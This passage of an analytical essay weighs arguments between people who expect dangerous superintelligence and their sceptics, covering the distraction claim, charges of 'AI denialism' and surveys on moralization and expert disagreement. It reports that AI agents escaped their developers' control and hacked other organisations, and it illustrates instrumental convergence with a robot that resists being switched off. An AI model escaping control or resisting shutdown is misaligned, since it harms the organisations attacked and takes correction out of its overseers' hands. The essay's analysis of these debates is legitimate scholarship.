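Many critics would object to the warnings even if nobody profited from them, because they think talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing. O'Sullivan gives the examples of warehouse workers whose every movement an algorithm directs, and poorly paid moderators who look at violent images all day so that AI can learn to filter them. He argues that any time spent on the dangers of an AGI that does not exist is taken away from these people.

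In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe, but participants still worried much more about present problems such as biased decisions and lost jobs.

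The researchers do not seem to have wanted to vindicate the doomers. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Hoes describing the existential fears as "sci-fi doom" and says any bias she had would have pushed her towards the opposite result. The experiments are strong evidence that reading about extinction does not make an ordinary person stop caring about discrimination. They are weaker evidence about parliaments, newspapers and charities. A person can take on a second worry without dropping the first, but a committee that spends an afternoon on rogue superintelligence cannot also spend it on warehouses.

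*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks the distraction argument into two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that does not exist yet. The second is that these effects would distract people from present harms. Co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk from AI.

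Swoboda and colleagues found little support for either premise. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the rush of investment, and technology executives were already powerful before they talked about extinction. California's governor signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right. Laws that hold companies responsible for today's systems might also make future ones safer, so the two aims need not conflict. They concede that some trade-offs are likely. A regulator worried about bias, for example, might spend money on cleaning up training data, which would do little to prevent extinction.

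Both sides cite President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Swoboda and colleagues point out that it dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. O'Sullivan grants that it mentioned civil rights and labour, but objects that its strongest obligations applied to the largest models and to future systems. Both descriptions can be accurate, but they don't show what the order would have contained if nobody had worried about extinction. The Trump administration soon replaced it with one meant to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, which was a loss both for people worried about discrimination and for people worried about extinction.

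Researchers could use Coxon's resignation to test the claim about institutions more directly. Johnston cites polling in which AI's importance to the public rose more in one week than in the previous year, and many lawmakers began to call for regulation. Researchers could count the hearings, bills and newspaper articles about biased algorithms and working conditions before and after September 2026. If O'Sullivan is right, those numbers should have fallen as the warnings spread.

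## The argument that sceptics are in denial

Believers have a debunking explanation of their own. Many of them think that sceptics can see what AI is doing but cannot bear to admit it. The argument has three premises:

1. AI's progress is plain to anyone who looks.
2. Sceptics reject it anyway.
3. The best explanation is that they are afraid, proud or worried about their status.

### Newton, Rosenberg and Mounk

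The technology journalist Casey Newton made an early version of the argument in December 2024, in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. After attending a conference in Berkeley, he divided AI's critics into two kinds. External critics, who post on social networks and write newsletters, think AI "is fake and sucks". Internal critics, who build or study AI, think it is "real and dangerous". Newton sided with the internal critics. He pointed to ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users and to a file he kept of surprising uses of AI, such as detecting tuberculosis from a patient's voice. He accused the external critics of "staring at the floor" of AI's abilities while its makers raised the ceiling, and of taking comfort in the idea that AI would soon go away.

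Newton's main example was Gary Marcus, who had published questions that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong. GPT-4 answered them all correctly. Marcus told Newton that developers often train new models on the exact examples he publishes, so the models pass those but still fail on slight variations. That is a good reason not to test models with old questions, but it cannot explain how AI has since helped to prove theorems that nobody had proved before.

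Louis Rosenberg, who runs the company Unanimous AI, gave the argument its usual name a year later in *The rise of AI denialism*, published by Big Think. After GPT-5's mixed reviews, pundits had begun to say that progress had stalled and that AI produced only "slop". Rosenberg replied by citing a survey from around the start of 2020, in which computer scientists put the chance that AI could write simple sorting programs by 2033 at 75 percent. He reported that GPT-5 beat every human team at the world finals of a university programming contest in 2025. He concluded that society was in denial, the first of the five stages of grief, because people might soon lose "cognitive supremacy" to machines. Rosenberg has also written about the risks of superintelligence for over a decade, and Voices of VR's *Socratic dialogue on the future of AI* reports that he argued the side against AI in a 2026 debate.

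The political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, finds three kinds of denial in the mainstream press. Some journalists call AI incompetent, some call it a "stochastic parrot" that strings words together by probability without understanding them, and some play down its effect on the economy. Mounk compares them to someone in Manchester at the start of the Industrial Revolution who was too busy studying molehills to notice a mountain, and calls their efforts "little more than cope", slang for a comforting story. He especially criticises a New Yorker essay whose author found AI "frankly gross" and admitted that she had never used ChatGPT. According to Ethics Unwrapped, an educational programme at the University of Texas, the writer Richard Susskind has met many such critics and calls their attitude "irrational rejectionism".

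### Three things called denial

Writers who say sceptics are in denial use the word for three different attitudes: denying what AI can do now, doubting what it will do later, and refusing to accept that its spread is inevitable. The evidence refutes only the first.

Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* collects dismissals of AI from American left-wing magazines and writers. The Nation wrote that AI knows things only as a calculator knows that 2 plus 3 is 5. The novelist Cory Doctorow called it "just a word guessing program". These descriptions are partly right, since language models do produce text by predicting what comes next, but how a machine works does not settle what it can do. Transformer compares the mistake to arguing that carbon dioxide cannot warm the planet because it is only 0.04 percent of the atmosphere. Anyone who says in late 2026 that AI is useless, or that it has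 stopped improving, is denying facts.

Those who accuse sceptics of denial exaggerate too. Mounk writes that in most fields AI now rivals "all but the most gifted humans". Epoch AI's staff tried models on their own work and found that none met their standard for an employee, so a reader can reject Mounk's claim without being in denial. Mounk also concedes that neither the mass disruption of office work nor the promised gains in productivity have arrived. The economists he criticises agree, but differ with him about what will happen next. He attributes the delay to the time firms need to reorganise, and to strict rules and professional interests in fields such as medicine. This is a good explanation, but Narayanan and Kapoor use much the same delays to argue for the sceptical side.

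Doubts about the future of AI are different, because there is no fact yet to deny. Rosenberg calls people "denialists" if they insist that machines will never match human creativity or emotional intelligence, and replies that there is "no proof that AI will not surpass us". He is right that "never" is too confident, but the lack of proof that AI won't surpass us is not evidence that it will.

Some sceptical predictions about AI have already proved wrong. In autumn 2025 the magazine n+1 wrote that AI's pace of improvement "will stall", and three much better models came out within weeks. Early that year the journalist Max Read made a milder mistake in *The AI backlash backlash*, where he wrote that evidence of a slowdown was growing. Read calls himself an AI sceptic, but in the same article he said that the models had become much more reliable since 2022 and that he used them to transcribe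 recordings. He misjudged a trend, as believers have often done, and his mistake can be explained without a theory of grief.

Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, helped coin the phrase "stochastic parrot". In *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, Bender (2026) objects that Rosenberg treats AI's arrival as inevitable and leaves people only the choice of whether to prepare for it. She says she and her allies are trying to stop that future, not hiding from it. Her examples include activists organising against huge data centres and workers resisting new technology imposed on them.

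Bender is right that evidence about what a machine can do does not show that people have to adopt it. Concorde flew faster than sound for 27 years, and when it retired in 2003, its passengers went back to slower planes.

The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman disagrees in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, calling refusal "the left's version of climate denial". He argues that if campaigners stop a data centre in California, a company will build it in Texas, or in Abu Dhabi if Texas stops it too. He may be right about where the data centres would go, but he also calls for international agreements on AI like the treaties on nuclear weapons, so he evidently thinks governments can restrain the technology if they act together. His disagreement with Bender is therefore largely about tactics. Nobody would call campaigners climate deniers for closing a coal mine, even though another country might dig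 more coal as a result.

Bender's reply is weaker on what AI can do. She rejects the premise that "AI" is a single thing. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, agree that the term does not refer to one coherent thing, and warn protesters that attacking "AI" as if it were one agent reinforces the companies' hype. That is sensible advice, but it doesn't answer claims about particular systems. People can stop saying "AI" and still ask what Claude did for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Bender also rejects the business professor Ethan Mollick's suggestion that critics test AI on the hardest cases they can find, saying it is not her job to do the companies' testing for them. She is entitled to refuse, but critics who don't try the strongest systems are badly placed to say what those systems cannot do.

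### Who the deniers are

In Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* (2026), the lawyer Richard Stevens objects to the word "denialist". *Denialism* means systematically rejecting established facts, whereas *denial* is a way of coping with something painful. Stevens argues that Rosenberg shifts from one meaning to the other, so that people who disagree with him look disturbed. Rosenberg also doesn't name any of the pundits he is diagnosing. Stevens accepts that someone who said "AI systems never improve" would be a denialist, but thinks most critics make narrower complaints. Calling them denialists is *poisoning the well*, or discrediting speakers in advance so that nobody considers what they say.

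The merit of Stevens's distinction between denialism and denial doesn't depend on his views about evolution, though an opponent could easily use them to discredit him. He has argued for intelligent design and is a fellow of a centre at the Discovery Institute, which promotes it, so he rejects one of the best-supported conclusions in science. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, suggests that people who doubt evolution are more likely to doubt the risks of AI as well.

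Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI in education, answered Newton within days by listing the people he thought Newton had misdescribed. In *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, Riley (2024) sorts sceptics into nine groups and asks whether each group thinks AI is fake or "sucks". He answers no for seven of them. Melanie Mitchell and other cognitive scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, but many of them expect progress by other methods. Teachers who fear that students will let AI do their thinking are assuming that it works.

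Only the group Riley calls "neo-Luddite" comes close to Newton's description. Its members, who include the journalist Ed Zitron, think AI may soon be abandoned like other failed technologies. Riley gives Marcus a category of his own, because his criticisms fit several of the other categories and he loves AI for what it might become. When Riley pressed Newton to name sceptics besides Marcus, Newton named only Zitron and the blog Pivot to AI. Even Newton admits in the essay that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly".

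Riley is a sceptic himself, and he mostly listed scholars and writers whose work he values, so his list cannot show what everyone else believes. According to Read, the accusers were reacting to a dismissive mood on social media, and that mood is real. For example, Transformer cites a post with more than 70,000 likes claiming that ChatGPT doesn't know things and merely "autocompletes sentences". Premise 2 is therefore true of many people online and some magazine writers, but false of most of the experts on Riley's list.

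### The comparison with climate denial

The word "denier" gets much of its force from the argument over climate change, and Bregman compares the two debates at length. He recalls Al Gore showing audiences a chart of rising carbon dioxide in 2006, and the deniers who retreated from one claim to the next. They said that the planet wasn't warming, then that people weren't the cause, then that it wouldn't be so bad, and finally that it would cost too much to fix. AI sceptics, he says, have retreated from "it's a parrot" to "it can't reason", then to "no serious business uses it" and "it's a bubble". He now tells his fellow progressives that "the deniers are us", though he used to think of denial as a disease of the right.

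Bregman convincingly corrects the claim, which sceptics often attribute to an MIT report, that 95 percent of companies' AI trials bring no measurable return. The 95 percent includes the 80 percent of companies that had never run a trial, so the 5 percent that succeeded are a quarter of those that had. His story of sceptics in retreat is less convincing, because it attributes different people's opinions to one imaginary sceptic. A linguist who compared language models to parrots in 2021 may never have shared the views of an economist who doubts OpenAI's valuation.

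Comparing AI sceptics to climate change deniers also works only if there is a consensus for the sceptics to reject. Nearly all climate scientists accept that humans are warming the planet, and that conclusion rests on long temperature records and well-understood physics. Some of AI's current abilities are similarly well established. For example, when an AI writes a mathematical proof that a computer can check, mathematicians don't have to rely on expert opinion to know whether it is correct.

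No such consensus exists on whether superintelligence is near. Most AI researchers in the survey that the AI Now Institute cites doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. Yampolskiy notes that a 2009 panel convened by the main American association of AI researchers was also sceptical about an intelligence explosion. If denial meant disagreeing with most experts, the term would have applied to the believers. Believers can correctly answer that experts have repeatedly underestimated AI, as Rosenberg's survey about sorting programs showed. But they can then no longer appeal to the authority of experts, which is what makes "denier" such a damaging word.

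Yampolskiy thinks AI may be extremely dangerous, but he was more careful than later accusers. He modelled "AI risk denial" on climate denial, defining it as unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk. But he applied the word "denial" only to doubts about risks from existing systems. He thought it reasonable to call doubts about superintelligence "skepticism", because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test a machine that has not been built. The consensus he appeals to is also largely among AI safety researchers. Many people enter that field because they are already worried about AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among climate scientists. O’Sullivan thinks the story of a coming superintelligence has "very little to do with any scientific consensus".

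In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50 percent, yet considers the most important questions still open. If they are, a person who puts the chance at 1 percent may be badly wrong but is not denying a known answer.

Tobacco and oil companies paid to keep the public in doubt about the harm they did. The historian Naomi Oreskes, who documented this, discusses what it means for AI in *Weaponizing Uncertainty*, an episode of the podcast *Your Undivided Attention*. By analogy, the people to watch would be those who profit from AI and say it is safe. Doubts about AI's abilities don't fit this pattern well, because they hurt AI companies' share prices. Doubts about its dangers fit much better, and Johnston found industry groups promoting them after Coxon resigned.

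### The Nation and the "AI risk deniers"

In September 2026 the charge of denial appeared in The Nation, a left-wing magazine that had earlier compared AI to a calculator. That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that AI agents had escaped their control and hacked other organisations. Outsiders had uncovered some of the break-ins before the companies admitted them. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, expected progressive critics of AI to raise the alarm, but he writes that "a surprisingly large subset" dismissed the reports as marketing, and some called Coxon's resignation a publicity stunt. Futrelle asks how a man who attacks a company as he resigns could be advertising it.

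Futrelle has a better case than Rosenberg because he mostly accuses people of dismissing events that have happened. A company may exaggerate its product's power, but an incident exposed by outside investigators is unlikely to be its publicity stunt. Futrelle also wants governments to regulate AI aggressively, so critics of the industry cannot easily dismiss him as its mouthpiece.

But sceptics can accept that the incidents happened and still doubt that AI will cause human extinction, because the incidents do not show that it will. Futrelle himself says that the agents "didn't display superhuman intelligence". He adds that some people who doubt that AI is about to take over still saw that criminals could direct similar agents against government websites or water plants. Pinker similarly distinguishes AI safety from AI doom.

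Other magazines with left-leaning readers took different positions. In Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball called the extinction story one "imposed by the AI industry itself", which is close to the view Futrelle attacks. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argued that AI is already doing harm, partly because exaggerated claims have encouraged armies and hospitals to use it before it is ready. This argument does not involve denying any of the summer's events. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* argued that AI could cause many kinds of catastrophe, whether or not extinction is one of them.

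### Fear and pride as explanations

Premise 3 has the same form as the argument that belief in superintelligence is a religion, since both explain a belief by the psychology of the people who hold it. Sceptics say believers long for a saviour, and believers say sceptics cannot face being surpassed. The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, attributes the excitement about AI to dissatisfaction with modern life and to people's habit of assuming their own time is the most important. DeBoer and Rosenberg could both be right about their opponents' motives and still both be wrong about AI.

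Ynetnews' *Why even the smartest minds are in denial about AI* gives the most detailed account of the motives for denial. Keren Shahar, who wrote it and teaches people to use generative AI, describes a chief executive who tried the technology and called it "a toy". She thinks that clever people are especially good at finding arguments to protect their egos, and that they look for AI's mistakes to reassure themselves. An artist told her that AI's imitation of a personal style felt as if a burglar had come in and touched the brushes but stolen nothing.

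The artist's distress is believable, but Shahar's diagnosis is very hard to test. Mounk and Susskind complain that sceptics haven't used AI, whereas Shahar says her sceptics have used it and understood it too well. If avoiding AI and finding faults after trying it are both symptoms of denial, nothing a sceptic does could count against the diagnosis. Shahar even agrees with her sceptics that AI still requires human judgement, yet when they say so, she treats it as part of the defence.

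Fear is also a poor explanation of who doubts AI. Yudkowsky and Coxon fear it more than almost anyone, yet they expect it to become enormously powerful. Rosenberg says he feels overwhelmed too, but he has not gone into denial.

Mounk unintentionally offers a simpler explanation for the press's neglect of AI. He admits he struggles to act on his own belief because he is not a programmer, doesn't know the right people in the industry, and finds that articles about AI often attract few readers. Other editors may have the same problems. Transformer reports two ordinary reasons for doubt. The left-wing writer Matt Bruenig points out that the technology industry spent the previous decade promoting cryptocurrencies, which he considers useless for producing anything. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI's future at Cambridge, says that newcomers hear executives warn that their product might destroy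 the world, watch them build it, and conclude that the executives don't mean it.

People who doubt AI for these reasons may be wrong, but more information could change their minds. Some sceptics may still be protecting their pride, but we would need to study the sceptics themselves to find out how many. Newton, Rosenberg and Mounk instead inferred the sceptics' motive from their opinion.

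## Moral conviction and why positions harden

Psychologists have questioned some opponents of AI to find out whether they have practical objections, which better technology might remove, or think that using AI is morally wrong.

*Moralization* occurs when a preference becomes a conviction about right and wrong. It can happen in a whole society as well as in one person. Ramezani et al. (2026) traced more than 20,000 concepts through 150 years of American English and found that things as different as diseases and world leaders had taken on moral meaning.

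The usual test of moral conviction is whether a person would keep a view if the facts about harm and benefit changed. Suppose Anna and Ben both refuse to eat meat. Anna thinks it is unhealthy, and would eat it if doctors convinced her it was good for her. Ben thinks killing animals is wrong, so no discovery about nutrition would change his mind. Psychologists call Ben's attitude *consequence insensitivity*. They also look for *quantity insensitivity*, the view that doing a little of something is as wrong as doing a lot, and *universalism*, the view that an act would be wrong even in a country where everyone accepted it.

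### The surveys of AI's opponents

Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and colleagues applied these tests to AI in a preprint, *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*. They first measured the moral language in 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Journalists moralized AI about as much as vaccines and genetically modified food, which are known for attracting moral opposition. In another version of the preprint, the researchers add that moral language surged after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E.

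Headlines are weak evidence of what the public thinks. Journalists write them to attract readers, and a headline about a lawsuit over a harmful chatbot may contain moral words even if its writer has no moral view of AI. So the researchers also surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions.

Opposition ranged from 6 percent of participants for the most popular use to 44 percent for the least popular. Most opponents showed all the signs of moral conviction: they would not change their minds if the benefits grew, thought a little was as bad as a lot, and applied their view to everyone. They were still a minority of the public. If "most" means more than half of the opponents of each use, people with an absolute objection made up between 22 and 44 percent of participants for the least popular use, and between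 3 and 6 percent for the most popular.

The pattern may not hold for every use of AI. An early version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reported that most opponents of AI art, AI companions and legal AI disregarded the risks and benefits, but it did not report this for the fourth use studied. Survey answers can also exaggerate how absolute a conviction is. Someone may say they oppose legal AI "no matter what" to show strong feeling, then relent when it is the only help a friend facing eviction can afford.

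The researchers also found that a single underlying factor best explained people's moral attitudes to the different uses of AI. Someone who moralized AI art, for example, was likely to moralize legal AI too. The researchers conclude that opponents have a general moral feeling about AI and are not weighing the risks and benefits of each use separately.

That reading is plausible, but a single principle could produce the same pattern. Someone who believes companies had no right to train AI on other people's work without permission has the same reason to object to an image generator as to a legal tool. The factor shows that the attitudes go together, but not whether a feeling or an argument connects them.

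People with a general attitude to AI can still distinguish between its uses. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?*, asked 589 Americans to rate 100 uses of AI, and the ratings ranged from highly unacceptable to fully acceptable. This doesn't contradict the single factor, because one person may rate every use lower than another person does and still agree about which uses are the most acceptable.

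Opponents with moral objections usually gave practical reasons when they explained themselves. A summary reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) draws a harsh conclusion about anyone who offers one weak reason after another: "you're probably not watching someone think. You're watching someone feel." That is sometimes true, but people also give practical reasons because they expect a stranger to find them more persuasive than a statement of principle. And someone with three reasons for a view does not have to abandon it when one fails.

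### Conviction and later behaviour

The last study compared people's survey answers with what they later did. The researchers brought participants back 75 and 573 days after the earlier surveys and gave them a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. People who had moralized AI more in the survey used it less, and an increase of one standard deviation in moralization went with a 42 percent decrease in use.

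This is the best evidence in the preprint, because refusing useful help means giving something up, unlike ticking a box. The 19-month gap also matters because AI improved enormously in that time, which should have weakened a purely practical objection to unreliable tools.

The link between moral conviction and lower use of AI does not prove that the conviction caused people to avoid it. People who moralize AI may also have less practice with it, or may not have noticed that it has improved, and either would make them less likely to use it. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change some participants' convictions and see whether their use of AI changed too.

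Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School ran a similar test on jobs to separate objections to AI's performance, which fade as it improves, from objections of principle, which do not. They collected 23,570 ratings of 940 occupations, according to their abstract, which is reprinted in Market Design's *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026). According to Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, the 2,357 participants accepted automating about 30 percent of occupations with the AI of the time. When Friis and Riley asked them to imagine AI that was better and cheaper than a person, the figure rose to 58 percent.

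Much of the resistance to automation in this survey was therefore about how well AI performs. Harvard's D3 reports that a few jobs, including those of clergy, childcare workers and therapists, remained off limits however good the AI was. But 94 to 96 percent of participants approved of AI as a tool to help people work, so someone who would never accept a robot priest may still be happy for a priest to use AI to write a newsletter.

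### Opposing AI and doubting its ability

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* is about opposition to using AI, which is different from doubting what it can do. Some people oppose AI because it works. An illustrator whose clients have switched to an image generator, for example, has little reason to think the technology will never work well. Luccioni and LaCroix report that illustrators, costume designers and animators are losing work to AI, and they cite a 2026 poll in which 99 percent of visual artists disliked it and 85 percent refused to use it at all.

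The surveys therefore can't show that sceptics doubt superintelligence for moral reasons. Moral objections to AI might make people underestimate it, but the researchers did not test that.

The findings fit the doomers even less well. Yudkowsky opposes building superintelligence because he thinks it would kill everyone, and the Future of Life Institute's proposed ban would end once scientists and the public were satisfied. Both positions depend on consequences, so by the usual test they are not moral convictions, however passionately people hold them. The Vatican's objection to worshipping AI is different, because no improvement in the machine would remove it.

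### Whether such convictions are reasonable

A moral conviction can be rational even if facts about harm and benefit would not change it. Most people would still condemn slavery if an economist proved that it raised national income, and would disapprove of anyone who wanted to see the figures before deciding. Philosophers call a principle *deontological* if it forbids or requires certain acts regardless of the results. Many respectable moral theories contain such principles, though philosophers disagree about how many there should be.

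The preprint's lead author, Oldemburgo de Mello, takes up this objection in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026). She accepts that a deontological rejection of AI could be reasonable, then asks whether it actually is, given what people know about AI and about how moralization works.

Whether evidence should change someone's mind about AI probably depends on their objection. A person can reasonably believe that nobody should use an artist's work without permission, and refuse to trade that principle for convenience. Whether a company used a particular artist's work is a separate question of fact. "Chatbots use too much water" is mostly a factual claim, which someone should give up if the amount turns out to be small. A person who would keep this view whatever the figures showed is relying on some other objection, and would do better to state it.

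Absolute convictions can also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. Luccioni and LaCroix report that authors have lost book deals and places on prize lists because readers suspected them of using AI. Programs that claim to detect AI writing are often wrong, and early tests found them biased against non-native English speakers. If a publisher thinks a little AI use is as bad as a lot, a writer can lose a whole contract because of a false alarm about one paragraph.

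The title of an earlier essay by Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most*, suggests another possible drawback. Critics who refuse to discuss AI with the people who make the rules give up some influence over those rules. But refusing to take part can also be an effective protest, like a boycott, and her surveys do not show that critics are harder to persuade to join discussions than AI companies are.

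### How moral arguments change people's minds

An earlier set of experiments suggests one way opinions harden. In *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes* (2022), Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues gave Americans arguments against crime-surveillance technology or hiring algorithms, which help employers choose between applicants. Some participants read moral arguments about harm, lost liberty or unfairness. Others read practical arguments that the technology was expensive and inefficient. A control group read only a neutral description.

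The researchers then measured how strongly participants opposed the technology and how closely they connected their opinion to their beliefs about "fundamental right or wrong". The table gives the differences from the control group in standard deviations:

| | Surveillance (2,151 people) | Hiring, first experiment (1,590) | Hiring, second experiment (1,015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opposition after moral arguments** | 0.42 to 0.44 higher | 0.44 higher | 0.78 higher |
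| **Opposition after practical arguments** | 0.43 higher | 0.46 higher | 0.67 higher |
| **Moral conviction after moral arguments** | 0.16 to 0.24 higher | 0.22 higher | 0.55 higher |
| **Moral conviction after practical arguments** | 0.10 lower (possibly chance) | 0.15 lower | 0.20 lower |

Moral and practical arguments were about equally effective at turning people against the technology. But moral arguments made people see the issue more as a matter of right and wrong, while practical arguments made them see it less that way. Participants given moral arguments also reported more anger and disgust, which may help explain the difference. The researchers describe this part of their analysis as exploratory.

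Only the last experiment tested willingness to compromise. Participants played a game for real money in which they had to agree on a policy with someone who held the opposite view. Each player chose one of six policies, ranging from full use of the hiring algorithm to none, and they reached a deal only if both chose the same one. People who had read moral arguments offered their opponents less than the control group did, and were more likely to support a politician who refused to compromise.

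These effects were small. The difference in the game was 0.16 standard deviations, which means a randomly chosen person from the moral group would be less generous than one from the control group about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 if the arguments had made no difference. Practical arguments did not make people measurably more generous than the neutral description did, so the experiment gives little reason to think that changing the subject to cost will make opponents easier to deal with.

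The results still matter for people who campaign about AI. Jacob Coxon made a moral argument when he accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", and so did Marc Andreessen when he wrote in his manifesto that preventing AI from saving lives is "a form of murder". If the experiments are a good guide, such language may win supporters who then find it harder to compromise. A campaigner who expects to negotiate might persuade just as many people by talking about costs. Moral language may better suit a campaigner who needs people to march or vote, since moral conviction also makes people more politically active, as Kodapanakkal and colleagues note.

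Reading a single message in an online experiment only weakly resembles years of argument on social media, where people hear the same accusations repeatedly, often from friends. Repetition might strengthen the effect, but these experiments did not test that.

### What people oppose when they oppose "AI"

Compromise is also difficult when people don't agree on what they are arguing about. Luccioni and LaCroix describe protest posters that show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for chatbots' water use. Vandals wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on the walls of Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal. Bengio, who founded Mila, has himself warned about the dangers of AI.

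Luccioni and LaCroix distinguish three problems with the word "AI". People use it for different things, such as a method, a product, a whole industry or a superintelligence that doesn't exist. They have no agreed test for whether something counts as AI. And the things they call AI, such as a program that spots tumours in scans and a chatbot that writes poems, may have no common nature that makes them a single kind of technology.

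This suggests another explanation for the single factor in the surveys. People may have one attitude to AI because the same word covers many different tools. Researchers could test this by describing the same set of tools, such as a legal tool and an image generator, to two groups and using the word "AI" with only one of them. If attitudes to the different tools were much less correlated in the group that never saw the word, the label would be part of the cause.

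Companies can take advantage of the same confusion. In a 2026 interview Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said people who want a sustainable future should "lean into AI". Luccioni and LaCroix reply that the programs most useful in climate research are mostly small ones that make predictions, whereas the large language models behind the boom in data centres have done little for the climate so far. When people argue about "AI" in general, protesters may therefore attack the useful programs too, and executives can cite those programs to defend the data centres.

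Luccioni and LaCroix also call the fear of AI a *moral panic*, the sociologist Stanley Cohen's term for public outrage far greater than the harm that provoked it. In Cohen's examples, the authorities usually turn the public against an unpopular group. They think the AI panic is "inverted" because the heads of AI companies spread and profit from alarm about their own products.

This part of the argument is weaker. Calling a fear a panic requires showing that it is out of proportion, but the paper is theoretical and measures neither the fear nor the harm. It also lists many harms as real, including pollution from data centres and lost jobs, so people who protest about those are hardly panicking by the paper's own standards.

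### The missing study of believers

Nobody appears to have published a study that gives the consequence test to people who expect superintelligence. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues compared how supporters and opponents of AI justified their views, but a person can support AI art without expecting machines to surpass humanity. The framing experiments included people who favoured surveillance or hiring algorithms, but all the persuasive messages argued against the technology.

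Verasight's *Most Americans land in the middle on whether AI is moral*, a survey of 1,000 people in early 2025, found that 25 percent considered AI more moral than immoral, including 5 percent who called it extremely moral, while 36 percent considered it more immoral than moral, and 8 percent extremely immoral. The survey does not show whether people in either group would change their minds if the facts changed.

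Researchers could easily adapt the test by asking accelerationists whether companies should build superintelligence even if it would probably leave most people worse off. An accelerationist who said yes would hold a conviction as absolute as that of any artist who refuses to use an image generator. Researchers could also ask doomers whether they would still oppose superintelligence if it were proved safe. Those who said yes would have an objection besides the danger.

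Forecasts need a different test, because whether AI will outperform scientists by 2030 is not a moral question. Researchers could measure how strongly believers and sceptics moralize AI, then show them the same new evidence about its abilities and record how much each person's forecast changes. If the people with the strongest moral views changed their forecasts least, that would be some evidence that moral conviction makes people slower to change their minds about the facts.

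## Why informed people still disagree

Moral conviction may explain why an illustrator refuses to use an image generator, but it explains much less about why two computer scientists who know the same models and use them every day disagree about whether AI will escape human control. Several research groups have studied people like these scientists to find out why they disagree.

### How well experts know the case for danger

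For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people who had worked or published in machine learning, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. About a tenth (111 people) replied. Roughly two-thirds of them were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Fewer than a dozen were AI safety researchers.

Their beliefs fell into two clusters. People who thought of AI as a controllable tool tended to say that future systems would have no goals of their own, that anyone could switch off a misbehaving AI, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who thought of advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself, and wanted technical researchers to worry about catastrophe.

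Field also asked participants how well they knew some central ideas of AI safety. One is *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of intelligent systems to pursue the same intermediate goals whatever their final goal is. For example, a robot sent to collect a parcel has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it can't collect the parcel if it's off. Only 21 percent of participants knew this idea well or fairly well, and 63 percent had never heard of it or knew only the name. Another is *scalable oversight*, ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Of the participants who knew about scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 percent agreed that people could always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

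Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing this research rather than disagreeing with it. That is possible, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey, and knowing these terms is part of their job. The link was also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in that belief. The most worried participants knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could equally blame their worry on ignorance of engineering.

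Field tested directly whether reading changes people's opinions, but the test was weak. Participants each read one short passage, chosen at random, then rated the same statements again. Three of the passages were warnings, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Only 87 people got that far, and their opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the shift was too small to rule out chance. If ignorance were the main obstacle, a clear explanation should have changed opinions more. But five minutes of reading may have little effect on someone who has thought about AI for years.

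The two clusters overlap more than the labels suggest. Field found that 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. These views are compatible, just as an engineer may think a bridge is much safer than newspapers report and still want it inspected.

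### What happened when opponents argued for weeks

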